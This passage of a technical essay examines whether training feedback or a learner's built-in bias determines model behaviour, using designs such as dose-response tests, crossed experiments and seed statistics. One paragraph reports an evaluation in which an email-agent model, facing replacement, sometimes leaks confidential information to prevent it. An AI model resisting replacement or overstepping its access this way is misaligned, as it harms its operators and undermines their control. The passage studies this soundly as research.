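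Adding a few counterexamples can even replace one shortcut with another. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, trained 1,191 small networks on sequences of numbers, again with the presence of a 2 as the shortcut. At first, the networks gave label 1 to sequences with a 2 and label 0 to the rest. They then added sequences that had the intended feature but no 2, and so had label 1. With up to about 2,000 of these in a training set of roughly 200,000, accuracy rose on such sequences but stayed flat or fell on sequences with neither feature. The networks seemed to replace "no 2 means label 0" with "no 2 means label 1", which is still a rule about the number 2. Only larger additions improved accuracy on every kind of sequence.

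Someone who tested those networks only on the kind of example that had been added would have reported steady progress. The developer therefore needs probes that separate the same two rules differently from the added examples. Even then, a model may follow the intended rule in some places and not in others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested individual agents on 122 versions of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Some agents reached the cheese in some positions but not in others.

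### Other differences between the training sets

Adding counterexamples to the training set may change the balance of labels as well as the evidence about two rules. In the experiments by Lovering and colleagues, every counterexample had the negative label. Half of the original training examples were positive, but only a quarter were positive when counterexamples made up 50 per cent of the set. A model could then do well on counterexamples just by giving the negative answer more often.

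This may have happened in the hardest task that Cruz and colleagues studied. With many counterexamples, GPT-2 earned a high reward on prompts that contained only the shortcut, but its reward dropped sharply on prompts with both features, where it should have written positive text. The researchers suggest that it had learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt. The training would have appeared successful to a developer who looked only at the counterexamples.

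Jha and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for changes in label balance and training set size. A matched control is more direct. Schreiber and Goldstein's secure-code runs provided one for the effects of further training in general. The assistant's developer could train one group of models on extra questions where the longer answer is correct, and another group on the same number of questions about the same subjects where the shorter answer is correct. If both groups become more accurate about February, the extra practice on those subjects may be responsible. If only the first group does, the evidence against brevity is a much better explanation.

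### What a large dose reveals

A behaviour that changes only after a lot of contrary evidence shows a strong bias in the learner. Suppose each judgement for the longer answer again multiplies the odds of "be correct" by nine, and the assistants switch only after the sixth. If they learned by Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of brevity must have started between 9⁵ (about 59,000) and 9⁶ (about 531,000) to one. Networks do not follow Bayes' rule exactly, so the amount of contrary evidence they need gives only a rough idea of the bias. It is also unclear whether the number of contrary examples or their share of the training set matters more. One per cent is 2,000 examples in a set of 200,000, but only 20 in the sets of 2,000 that Lovering and colleagues used for their language models.

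A learner might also fail to switch because it cannot learn the intended rule. To check this, Lovering and colleagues tested whether models could learn each intended feature when no shortcut was available. BERT and T5 were more than 99 per cent accurate on all 20 features, so they needed many counterexamples because they favoured the shortcut. An older kind of network could learn only 11 of the 20, which makes its dose-response results harder to interpret.

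## What happens when the learner is changed and the feedback is kept?

In the opposite experiment, the developer keeps the reward and changes the learner. Suppose two learners both earn full reward on the questions about April and Australia, but one then answers "28" for February and the other "28, or 29 in a leap year". Then the reward did not fix the answer for any range of learners that includes both. Two disagreeing seeds of one learner would also show this, but they share that learner's bias and may never disagree. By changing the learner, the developer can choose biases that ought to lead to different answers.

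### Two explanations for the same cheese preferences

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) changed the learner by training it on extra documents before fine-tuning. They prepared chat transcripts in which an assistant states its preferences in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could come from valuing things that are cheap and easy to find, from valuing things that are American, or from a rule that is only about cheese.

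The researchers wrote one specification that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by support for America. They generated a collection of documents from each specification and trained a separate copy of the base model Llama 3.1-8B on each collection. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on the cheese transcripts. In tests on subjects absent from the transcripts, the copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the copy trained on the documents about America endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

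Li and colleagues averaged the results over four training seeds and gave error bars of one standard error. With four seeds, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average would be about three times as wide as those bars. Runs can also agree within each condition even though the conditions differ. A developer who had used only the affordability documents could have trained the same four seeds, found that they leaned towards cheaper art and transport, and concluded that the cheese transcripts had taught this value.

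The tests were imperfect because each value had its own set of questions, so a model that favoured both cheap things and American things could have scored highly on both sets.

### What the documents add

The feedback under test is the cheese transcripts, which were the same for both copies. The documents are also training data, but they came earlier, so in this comparison they count as part of the learner, as pretraining text does when the question is about preference labels.

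The texts were an overt influence. The published pro-America collection, *Model Spec Midtraining - Pro-America vs Pro-Affordability*, contains 6,400 texts about an assistant called Llama, including mock surveys, product reviews, podcast transcripts and internal company reports. About 1,400 of them cover its "core nationalistic philosophy", and another 800 cover the foreign cheeses it dislikes. Later instruction tuning teaches the model that it is Llama, so the descriptions come to apply to it.

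Such documents might make a model more pro-American even without training on the cheese transcripts. As a control, Li and colleagues gave some models the documents and general instruction tuning but no transcripts. These models expressed the values less strongly in new areas than models given both the documents and the transcripts.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, proposed a stricter comparison. Let T(d, c) be how often a model expresses a value, where d is 1 if it read the documents and 0 if not, and c is 1 if it trained on the cheese transcripts and 0 if not. They calculate

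T(1, 1) − T(0, 1) − T(1, 0) + T(0, 0).

Suppose the documents raise the rate from 0.40 to 0.50 in models that weren't trained on the transcripts, and from 0.45 to 0.70 in models that were. The difference between the two increases is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. A positive difference means the documents have a larger effect when the model also trains on the transcripts, as we would expect if the documents change what the model learns from the transcripts.

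Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese experiment on six models, reconstructing the materials that Li and colleagues had not released. The table gives the results, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 (−0.083 to 0.003) | 0.160 (0.110 to 0.210) |
| Gemma | 0.115 (0.069 to 0.162) | 0.043 (0.004 to 0.081) |
| OLMo | −0.008 (−0.056 to 0.039) | 0.092 (0.049 to 0.136) |
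| Qwen | −0.025 (−0.068 to 0.018) | 0.020 (−0.029 to 0.069) |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.199 (0.139 to 0.260) | 0.010 (−0.032 to 0.052) |
| Granite | 0.084 (0.039 to 0.129) | 0.062 (0.019 to 0.106) |

Baines and colleagues describe the effects as small and inconsistent. Llama had the largest effect for America but none for affordability, and Nemo had the reverse. Each result comes from a single seed, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs. That variation, or differences in the materials, could partly explain the disagreement with Li and colleagues about affordability in Llama.

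If models that received the same transcripts express the value to different degrees, the transcripts did not fix it, even where the effect is zero. But when the effect is zero, the transcripts may not have influenced the value at all, and we wouldn't expect feedback to fix a behaviour it doesn't affect. A positive result is more interesting, because the same transcripts then support different values in different learners.

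Li and colleagues found larger effects in a more realistic test. In it, a model working as a company's email agent receives information that it may be replaced, and can try to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential information. They fine-tuned two Qwen models on conversations that demonstrated good conduct and included written reasoning. Qwen2.5-32B then acted harmfully in 48 per cent of tests. A copy that was first trained on documents explaining the principles behind that conduct, then fine-tuned in the same way, did so in 5 per cent. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 14 and 7 per cent.

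More feedback reduced the difference between the learners. Li and colleagues increased the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000, and at 80,000 Qwen3-32B was almost never harmful, with or without the documents. That many examples may have fixed the behaviour for both learners. But the test could no longer detect a difference once both harm rates were near zero, and this comparison used only one seed.

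### Choosing crews by rule or by price

Baines and colleagues also designed an experiment in which the two rules give opposite answers to the same probe. A model has to assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. Under one rule, the Charter, a crew is eligible if it has enough skill, a light enough workload and any specialty the voyage requires. Priority goes to the eligible crew with the fewest voyages that year, with further rules for ties. The Charter never mentions price. Under the other rule, Coin, the crew that charges least gets the voyage.

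The researchers generated one collection of documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter and another about dispatchers who follow Coin. To keep other differences small, they used a planning program that was given neither rule to choose each document's title, audience and summary. The same language model then wrote both versions. They trained two copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, each on 190 million tokens from a different collection. They then gave both copies the same 8,192 examples, and in every example both rules led to the same choice of crew.

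On new cases where the rules conflicted, the copy given text about the Charter chose the Charter's crew 90 per cent of the time, and the copy given text about Coin chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. The choice therefore depended almost entirely on the learner rather than on the examples.

The contrast was clearer in some models than in others. No amount of documents the researchers tried changed the choices of Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights. A team that tested only this model would have found no sign that the examples were ambiguous.

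The training method mattered too. With supervised fine-tuning of a larger Gemma 4 model, the Charter documents increased the share of Charter choices by 34 per cent over a control. Under reinforcement learning without written reasoning, on the same kind of ambiguous cases, the difference fell to 8 per cent, and both versions mostly chose the cheapest crew. The cases did not favour low prices, since both rules earned the same reward on every one, but someone who saw only the second result could have concluded that they did. The near-agreement must have come from something else the learners shared, such as the starting model or the way reinforcement learning changed it.

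A few disambiguating examples could overcome the influence of the documents. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2 per cent) with ones that favoured Coin over the Charter, the copy that had read about the Charter followed it only 13 per cent of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the Charter about as often as before. Asking the models trained with and without these replacements which rule they preferred would therefore have missed the large difference in their choices. Most conditions in this study had only one seed.

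OpenAI found that, after further training, a model given documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests as one given documents about misbehaving AI. The later training may have determined the behaviour of both. Alternatively, the documents may never have changed the biases that matter in those tests, in which case the two learners were alike in the relevant way.

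### Tree-structured and sequential networks

Changing the architecture is a more drastic way to change a learner's bias. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, compared sequential networks, which read a sentence word by word, with networks that combine its words following its grammatical tree. All the networks learned from invented sentences with a vocabulary of 75 words.

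In one task, the networks turned statements into questions. As in the unicorn example, they could move either the main clause's auxiliary verb or the first auxiliary, and the training questions fitted both rules. In the other task, they changed verbs from the past tense to the present. "My zebra by the yaks swam" should become "my zebra by the yaks swims", because the verb agrees with "zebra". A network that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun produces "swim" instead. The training sentences again fitted both rules.

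The next table shows how often four kinds of network followed the grammatically correct rule on the probes. Each figure is the median of 100 runs.

| Network | Questions | Verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1% | 4% |
| Sequential, with brackets marking the grammatical structure | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-structured, with incorrect trees | 5% | 7% |
| Tree-structured, with correct trees | 99% | 94% |

The second and third rows help explain the difference between the first and the last. The successful tree networks received the correct grammatical analysis of each sentence and its answer, which ordinary sequential networks lacked. But sequential networks given that information as brackets still did not prefer the correct rule, and neither did tree networks given the wrong trees. Networks preferred the correct rule only when the correct analysis controlled how they combined the words.

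A sequential network might also have failed because it could not represent the correct rule. McCoy and colleagues checked this by training both kinds of network on sentences that distinguished the rules. Both learned whichever question rule the data supported, with 100 per cent accuracy on the first word. On verbs, the sequential networks reached 91 per cent and the tree networks 99 per cent for either rule. The networks therefore differed in which rule they preferred when the data fit both, and clear evidence could override that preference.

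The verb task also shows the risk of comparing architectures that are too similar. McCoy and colleagues trained eight sequential designs that learned the task, with three kinds of processing unit and different ways of looking back at earlier words. They added a ninth, the ON-LSTM, which was designed to favour grammatical structure. In all nine, the median score for the correct rule was 5 per cent or less. Someone who trained each design 100 times could have cited agreement among 900 networks as evidence that the sentences taught the nearest-noun rule. But the tree networks showed that the same sentences were also compatible with the correct rule.

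The ON-LSTM's result is a reason to measure a learner's bias rather than assume it matches the design. Conversely, details with no obvious connection to grammar had large effects on the question task. Limiting the range of the numbers stored in one sequential network raised its median score for the correct rule from 5 to 43 per cent. Scores also varied between seeds, from 17 to 90 per cent in one design, so anyone comparing one run per architecture could easily have mistaken a difference between seeds for a difference between designs.

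### Choosing the bias through the starting weights

Changing a network's architecture often changes what it can represent and how fast it learns, as well as its bias. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) instead kept the architecture and tried to choose the bias through the starting weights.

McCoy and Griffiths began with a Bayesian model that learns formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. In one such language, every string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, as in "aabb". The model's prior favours languages with short definitions. They drew languages at random from this prior and used them to train an LSTM over 25,000 rounds. In each round, a copy of the network trained on strings from one language and was then tested on other strings from it. They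 then adjusted the original network's weights so that a copy would do better on the test after the same brief training.

If the copy takes only one training step, the procedure looks for starting weights θ that minimise

E_L[ℓ_test(θ − α∇ℓ_train(θ))].

L is a language drawn from the prior, ℓ_train and ℓ_test are the losses on its training and test strings, and α is the step size. The expression in the inner brackets gives the copy's weights after training, so optimising the formula favours starting weights from which a network learns well. These starting weights do not need to encode any particular language.

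The resulting network could learn formal languages from a few examples. When McCoy and Griffiths trained it on English text, it did better than a standard network on some tests, including one of recursion (the nesting of one structure inside another of the same kind). Both networks received the same text, so the text alone did not determine how they handled nested structures.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) disputes that McCoy and Griffiths's method installs a prior. A prior assigns a probability to every hypothesis and influences the learner throughout learning. Starting weights are a single point, and later training only minimises prediction error from there. McCoy and Griffiths stopped that training after 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues continued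 for about 50 more, the network's predictions on new strings became worse, most clearly in languages with many possible strings. A Bayesian learner would normally resist such overfitting.

They also tested longer strings from the language of a's and b's. After training on 1,000 examples with at most 16 a's, the network scored perfectly on the original measure, which uses the 25 most frequent strings. But it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 a's, and beyond that it predicted the end too early. The Bayesian model had learned the exact rule, which works for any length.

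If different starting weights lead to different behaviour after training on the same data, it matters little whether those weights count as a "prior". It matters more when two learners agree, because their biases may have been less different than the developer intended, or one bias may have faded during long training.

### Texture bias and the data pipeline

Even architectures with different biases can agree because of how the developer prepares the data. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced much of these networks' preference for texture over shape to data augmentation, which means randomly altering training images to add variety. The preference had looked like a property of the networks themselves because researchers found it in many of them. Kalischek, Daudt and colleagues (2022), in *BiasBed*, call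 it well documented.

One common alteration is to crop the image. A crop of an elephant photograph may cut off the animal's outline but leave much of its wrinkled skin, and it keeps the label "elephant". A network trained on many such crops can label them more accurately by relying on skin. If every laboratory uses similar crops, networks with different architectures can all learn to rely on skin. The cause is the cropping, not the original labelled photographs or the architectures, so a developer who varied only the architecture would not discover it.

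Image augmentation is part of the learner, so a set of learners meant to test the labels should include different ways of preparing the images. The maze agents agreed on the yellow gem for a similar reason.

A developer also has to check that an attempt to change the bias succeeded. Kalischek and colleagues compared existing methods for making networks rely less on texture, and found that some did not significantly reduce this reliance. They used formal significance tests because training was unstable with some of the methods. If a network trained with an ineffective method agrees with an ordinary one, the labels may still allow a preference for shape. Similarly, the three architectures in the equal-cue experiment all relied on colour, even though they differed in many ways.

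### Searching for another rule

A developer can train a model to disagree with an existing one, rather than guess which learner might follow a different rule. Teney and colleagues did something similar with their four-block images by penalising networks for relying on the same features. Other methods compare the models' answers directly. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) presents one called D-BAT, which trains models to agree on the training data and disagree on a second set of inputs, which needs no labels.

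Suppose there are two possible answers and the first model is already trained. Let p₁(u) and p₂(u) be the probabilities that the two models give to the first answer on an unlabelled input u. If each model picked its answer at random with these probabilities, they would disagree with probability

D(u) = p₁(u)(1 − p₂(u)) + (1 − p₁(u))p₂(u).

Training the second model then minimises

(1/n) Σ ℓ(h₂(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ(1/m) Σ [−log D(uⱼ)].

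The first sum is the ordinary loss of the second model, h₂, on the n labelled examples. The second sum penalises agreement on the m unlabelled inputs, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

The assistant's developer could use the questions about April and Australia as labelled examples, and unlabelled questions about February and leap years as the second set. If both models give "28" a probability of 0.9, D is 0.18 and the penalty is about 1.7. If the second model instead gives "28" a probability of 0.1, D rises to 0.82 and the penalty falls to about 0.2. Training therefore favours a second model that follows a rule other than "be brief" but still answers the original questions correctly, and "be correct" is one such rule.

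Many less useful rules would also satisfy the training objective. The second model could give the shorter answer to familiar questions and the longer one to any question about February, without considering which is right. *Agree to Disagree* acknowledges that the method can introduce a new shortcut instead of removing one if telling the two sets of inputs apart is easier than learning a different feature. The resulting rule resembles "grue" because it treats the two sets differently, and some rule of that kind fits any feedback.

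A second rule is more informative if it does well at something the training did not directly demand. For example, some of Teney and colleagues' networks scored above chance when only the house number or the clothing predicted the label, which a network that merely reversed its answers on unfamiliar inputs could not have done. However, the second rule is not necessarily the better one. *Agree to Disagree* stresses that a complex feature is preferable only if it explains the data better.

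*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) presents a method, DivDis, that first trains a set of models to fit the original labels but disagree on unlabelled inputs from the new situation. It then uses a few labels from that situation to choose one of the models. On highly underspecified datasets, this worked substantially better than earlier methods. The assistant's developer might need to check only a few answers about February, where the models have been trained to disagree. But those few labels are additional feedback, so the chosen model's good performance does not show that the original labels were sufficient.

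If a search finds a second model that fits the feedback equally well and answers the probe differently, the feedback is ambiguous. It might still fix the behaviour relative to a stated range of learners, because ordinary learners might never reach the second model. A failed search supports much weaker conclusions, because the unlabelled inputs may not include the cases on which the rules differ, the penalty may be too weak, or the other rule may be too hard for the network to learn. If the unlabelled inputs were all questions like the one about April, where the shorter answer is always correct, the models could disagree only if one of them got easy questions wrong. The developer would then see two models that agree despite pressure to differ, although both "be brief" and "be correct" still fitted every label.

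## What would an experiment that separates the explanations look like?

A developer can vary both the feedback and the learner by training every learner on every feedback set, which statisticians call a crossed design. Unlike an experiment that varies only one of them, this design can show whether the effect of the feedback depends on the learner.

### Three feedback sets and two learners

Suppose the developer of the brief-or-correct assistant prepares three feedback sets of 2,000 questions each. In every set, 1,800 questions resemble the ones about April and Australia, where the correct answer is the shorter one. The sets cover the same subjects and differ only in how the developer handles the other 200 questions, including one about the capital of Brazil.

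| Feedback set | Candidate answers | Rewarded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | "Brasília" and "Rio de Janeiro, the former capital" | "Brasília" |
| Favours brevity | "Brasília" and "Rio" | "Rio" |
| Favours correctness | "Brasília" and "Rio" | "Brasília" |

The two learners should have opposite biases. The developer could pretrain one on short, careless answers and the other on an encyclopaedia, keeping the architecture and optimiser the same. To check that the biases are opposite, the developer needs a separate ambiguous task, such as choosing between two summaries when the accurate one is always shorter. Measuring the bias on the experiment's own ambiguous questions would reveal one of the results that the developer is meant to predict.

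Such measurements depend on how long the learner trains. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) fine-tuned several architectures on small sets of examples and scored how well their biases matched the state of an Othello board. On one score, an LSTM ranked first after 10 training steps (0.81). After 100 steps, it ranked last (0.56) and a transformer ranked first (0.70). The developer should therefore measure the biases under conditions close to those of the main experiment.

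With five pretraining seeds for each learner, the developer has ten pretrained models. Fine-tuning each of them on all three feedback sets, with four seeds per set, takes 120 runs.

### Three patterns of results

The next table gives invented results for three possible outcomes. Each figure is the percentage of new probes on which the models choose the accurate answer, averaged over the 20 runs with that learner and feedback set.

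| Learner's bias | Feedback | Behaviour follows the feedback | Behaviour follows the learner | Behaviour follows the learner only when the feedback is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | Favours brevity | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Brevity | Ambiguous | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| Brevity | Favours correctness | 95 | 5 | 95 |
| Correctness | Favours brevity | 5 | 95 | 5 |
| Correctness | Ambiguous | 95 | 95 | 95 |
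| Correctness | Favours correctness | 95 | 95 | 95 |

If behaviour follows the feedback, both learners change their answers when the rewards change, and they agree on the ambiguous set. This result supports the claim that the feedback fixed the behaviour for these learners. But it should surprise the developer, who believed that both rules fitted the ambiguous set and that the learners preferred different rules. At least one of these beliefs is probably wrong. The set may contain evidence against brevity that the developer missed, for instance if some correct answers look shorter on the page but contain more tokens. Or both learners may prefer accuracy on this task, despite their opposite results on the summaries. The developer could check by recounting the lengths in tokens and adding a third learner.

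If behaviour changes with the learner, the feedback did not fix it, and agreement between seeds of one learner came from that learner's bias. The developer should then check the model's answers to the training questions. A brevity-biased model that still chooses "Rio" when the reward favours "Brasília" has not fitted the feedback. If it chooses "Brasília" but fails on new probes, it has probably learned exceptions for the training questions.

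If behaviour depends on the learner only when the feedback is ambiguous, both learners can learn either rule, and clear evidence overrides their biases. In that case, the original feedback was consistent with both rules, so each learner's bias determined which one it learned, and the 200 changed questions are enough to determine the rule for these two learners. McCoy, Frank and Linzen found this pattern in the tree-structured and sequential networks they trained to form questions.

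Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran an experiment with part of this design. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets with three seeds, and measured 32 cognitive biases. In one test for anchoring, for example, they compared how much a model allocated to a purpose with and without first asking it about allocating more than 74 per cent. They had chosen these two pretrained models because some of their biases pointed in opposite directions. When they swapped the datasets, most of the fine-tuned models kept the bias direction of the pretrained model they came from.

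Itzhak and colleagues also tested whether models with similar biases shared a pretrained model or a dataset. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher values mean more distinct groups, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, by dataset 0.028 and at random 0.014. They conclude pretraining is the main source of the biases. The result favours pretraining over these two datasets, but the groups overlap heavily. Neither dataset was designed to teach or remove a particular bias, so the experiment could not show how the models would respond to clear evidence. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture. The experiment used only one pretraining run of each, so it cannot separate differences between learners from differences between pretraining seeds.

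### Splitting the variance

The developer can describe each run's score as a sum:

Y = μ + F + L + FL + P + FP + e.

Here μ is the overall average, and F, L and P are the effects of the feedback set, the learner and the pretraining seed. The interaction terms FL and FP are how much the feedback's effect differs between learners and between pretraining seeds, respectively. The remainder, e, includes the effect of the fine-tuning seed.

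The invented results in the table's last column show how to split the variation among the six averages. Each is 45 points from their overall average of 50, so their variance is 45² = 2,025. The averages for the three feedback sets are 5, 50 and 95, which have a variance of 1,350, or 67 per cent of the total. The averages for the two learners are 35 and 65, which have a variance of 225, or 11 per cent. The remaining 22 per cent is the interaction between feedback set and learner.

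Reporting only that the learner explained 11 per cent of the variance would badly mislead the developer, because on the ambiguous set the learner accounts for the whole difference between 5 and 95. The percentages also depend on which feedback sets the experiment includes. If the set that favours brevity were left out, the feedback, the learner and their interaction would each account for a third of the variance. The developer should therefore publish the average for every combination of feedback set and learner alongside the variance shares, and compare the learners directly on the ambiguous set.

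### Why runs from one pretrained model are not independent

Karp and Fry (2021), in *What is the optimum design for my animal experiment?*, define an experimental unit as the entity that a researcher can independently assign to a treatment. In the assistant experiment, the developer can assign each fine-tuning run to a feedback set, but all twelve runs from one pretrained model have the same learner. The learner comparison therefore has only ten units, the pretrained models, even though it includes 120 runs and many more answers to probes.

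Counting the wrong unit can make weak evidence look overwhelming. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives an example that uses ten measurements from each of two rats to test whether the rats come from a population with an average of 50. Treating the measurements as twenty independent values gives p = 0.00000027. Treating the rats as the units gives p = 0.287 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from −46 to 119.

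The right unit also depends on the claim. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* points out that repeated measurements on one mouse mislead when the experiment is about a wider population. Fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model are suitable units if a company wants to know how that model responds to feedback, but it needs several pretraining runs to find out how a kind of learner responds.

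For p pretraining seeds with f fine-tuning seeds each, the average score has variance

σ_P²/p + σ_F²/(pf),

where σ_P and σ_F are the standard deviations due to the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. In Yang and Park's 43 randomly chosen networks, these were 3.6 and 2.1 percentage points. At those values, twenty fine-tuning runs from one pretrained network give an average with a standard error of 3.6 points. Five networks with four runs each reduce it to 1.7, and twenty networks with one run each reduce it to 0.9.

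The effect of the pretraining seed varies between probes. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned five pretrained copies of BERT with twenty seeds each. Their results imply that two runs from the same copy had a correlation of about 0.16 on a test for word-overlap shortcuts and about 0.55 on a test with spelling errors. Five copies give only rough estimates, but the difference is a reason to calculate the correlation separately for each kind of probe.

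The developer can compare feedback sets more precisely than they can compare learners, because each pretrained model trains on all three sets and so serves as its own control. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this advantage with 25 pretrained copies of BERT. The correlation between a model's gender bias about occupations and real employment statistics ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across pretraining seeds, and from 0.0 to 0.4 after further training on text with swapped pronouns. The ranges overlap, but comparing each copy with its own earlier version showed an average fall of 0.16 (p = 0.001).

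Sellam and colleagues could not pair models in this way when they compared the further training with pretraining on swapped pronouns from the start. The models pretrained on swapped pronouns had a correlation 0.064 lower, with p = 0.13 after allowing for chance differences in both the seeds and the 60 occupations tested. Allowing only for the seeds gave p = 0.005, which would have looked like strong evidence. The assistant's developer likewise has to allow for the choice of both probe questions and seeds.

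Even in a paired comparison, the effect of feedback may vary between pretrained models. In *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect*, Aarts, Dolan and colleagues (2015) simulated experiments in which a treatment's effect varied between animals. Analyses that ignored this variation falsely detected an average effect in up to about 20 to 50 per cent of cases, instead of the intended 5 per cent. The FP term in the formula for a run's score allows for such variation between pretrained models.

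Reusing fine-tuning seeds across feedback sets can also help, because comparing runs with the same seed removes some of the variation shared across the sets. In Guo and colleagues' experiment on English verbs, the seed with the largest change on the amplified set also had the largest change on the attenuated and reversed sets.

### Choosing probes before seeing the results

With 20 unrelated kinds of probe, each with a 5 per cent chance of showing a false difference, the chance of at least one false difference is 64 per cent. A developer who chose the probes after seeing the answers could report that one and leave out the rest. The choice of test can also affect the result unintentionally. Changing the colour of a line in the maze agents' test changed whether they seemed to prefer colour or shape. The developer should therefore write down the probes, the scoring and the result that each explanation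 predicts before training starts.

The probes should cover several ways in which the two rules differ:

| Question | Brief answer | Accurate answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many days are in February? | "28" | "28, or 29 in a leap year" |
| What is the capital of the United Arab Emirates? | "Dubai" | "Abu Dhabi" |
| How many minutes are in a day? | "144" | "1,440" |
| Is there life elsewhere in the galaxy? | "Yes" | "Nobody knows yet" |

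A model might give the accurate answer about February because it prefers answers that mention exceptions, and still choose "Dubai". D'Amour and colleagues found that performance on one kind of probe was often a poor predictor of performance on another. The rank correlation between two sets of questions about antonyms was 0.8, but between antonyms and spelling errors it was 0.2 or less.

D'Amour and colleagues also describe contrastive tests, which change one feature of an input and keep the rest the same. The developer could replace "Dubai" with "Dubai, the largest city in the country". A model that follows "be correct" chooses "Abu Dhabi" both times, whereas one that follows "be brief" chooses "Dubai" at first and switches to "Abu Dhabi" when the wrong answer becomes longer.

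The plan should also include rules for excluding runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports two outliers in accuracy among 50 pretraining runs, both with sudden spikes in training loss. A developer could exclude such runs because of the spikes, but not because they gave an unexpected answer to a probe.

Researchers sometimes have good reason to change a plan, and they should then report the original attempt. Yang and Park first tried copying representations between Pythia models at two middle layers, but this did no better than the control. The copying worked after they moved to deeper layers and gave it less weight in training. Because they disclosed the failed attempt, readers can see that the successful settings were not their first choice.

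### Updating the ten-run calculation

After ten runs agreed on "28", the probability that a shared bias had produced the answer was about 0.31. Suppose the developer trains the learner with the opposite bias on the same ambiguous feedback, changing nothing else, and its runs choose "28, or 29 in a leap year" instead.

If the feedback had fixed a rule, a flip would be unlikely, so the developer gives it a probability of 0.05, which allows for mistakes in the experiment. If a shared bias produced the original answer, a flip is likely, but the developer sets the probability at only 0.8 because the new learner's bias may not be as different as it seemed. If both answers were equally likely from the start, the probability is 0.5. To get the last column, the developer multiplies each of these illustrative probabilities by the explanation's earlier probability and divides by the sum of the products.

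| Explanation | After ten agreeing runs | Probability of the flip | After the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback fixed the intended rule | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Feedback fixed an unintended rule | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Feedback left the choice open, and a shared bias picks one rule 99% of the time | 0.31 | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| Feedback left the choice open, and each run picks either rule with equal probability | under 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.001 |

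The flip multiplies the odds of a shared bias, relative to either feedback explanation, by 16, while the ten agreeing runs changed those odds by only a tenth. In a less careful experiment, where mistakes could produce a flip 20 per cent of the time, the probability of a shared bias would rise only to 0.64.

If the answer had not flipped, the probability of a shared bias would have fallen to about 0.09. The probability of each feedback explanation would have risen to 0.46, because changing the learner does not distinguish an intended rule from an unintended one.

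### What is affordable for large models

The experiment's main expense is repeated pretraining. *Pythia* (2023) estimated that training its suite of language models with 25 random seeds would cost about $10 million in computing, and its developers trained one copy of each model. A developer who cannot pay for ten pretraining runs has three cheaper options.

One option is to use models that others have already pretrained several times with different seeds. The Pythia runs that Yang and Park fine-tuned come from van der Wal and colleagues' collection, which covers five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Overall accuracy in that collection was similar across most seeds, but agreement between seeds on individual multiple-choice answers was only about halfway between chance and perfect. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025)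 lists GPT-2 models with 117 million and 345 million weights, released with five seeds each. Another group trained ten 7-billion-weight models with different seeds but did not release them.

These collections provide pretraining seeds, but a crossed design also needs different learners. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) used two families of DataDecide models that differ in pretraining text and have several seeds each. A developer could treat these as two learners, but nobody chose the texts to produce opposite biases about brevity. The experiment also wouldn't test the developer's own, much larger model.

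Another option is to pretrain small replicas of the large model, with the same data and design. This still takes several seeds, because small models vary too. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among eight runs of 1.3-billion-weight models, and substantial differences even when only the starting weights varied. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), an extra training stage improved performance on general tasks by nearly the same amount in three seeds of a 3-billion-weight model (1.7 to 1.9 points), but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9.

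The replicas may also have different biases from the large model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement about the next token falls slowly as models grow, in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is the number of weights and γ was between 0.12 and 0.20 in public models. If this trend continued, models a thousand times larger than the replicas would disagree between a quarter and a little under half as much. Neither this measure nor the one Fehlauer and colleagues used shows which rule a model would follow on a probe. However, the small models that Fehlauer and colleagues studied never reconverged, so a split among the replicas might not occur in the large model.

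Developers can save money by letting several runs share the early part of pretraining, but this removes much of the variation they want to study. In small models that predict text character by character, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the share of disagreement lost as

0.857 × (b/T)^0.445,

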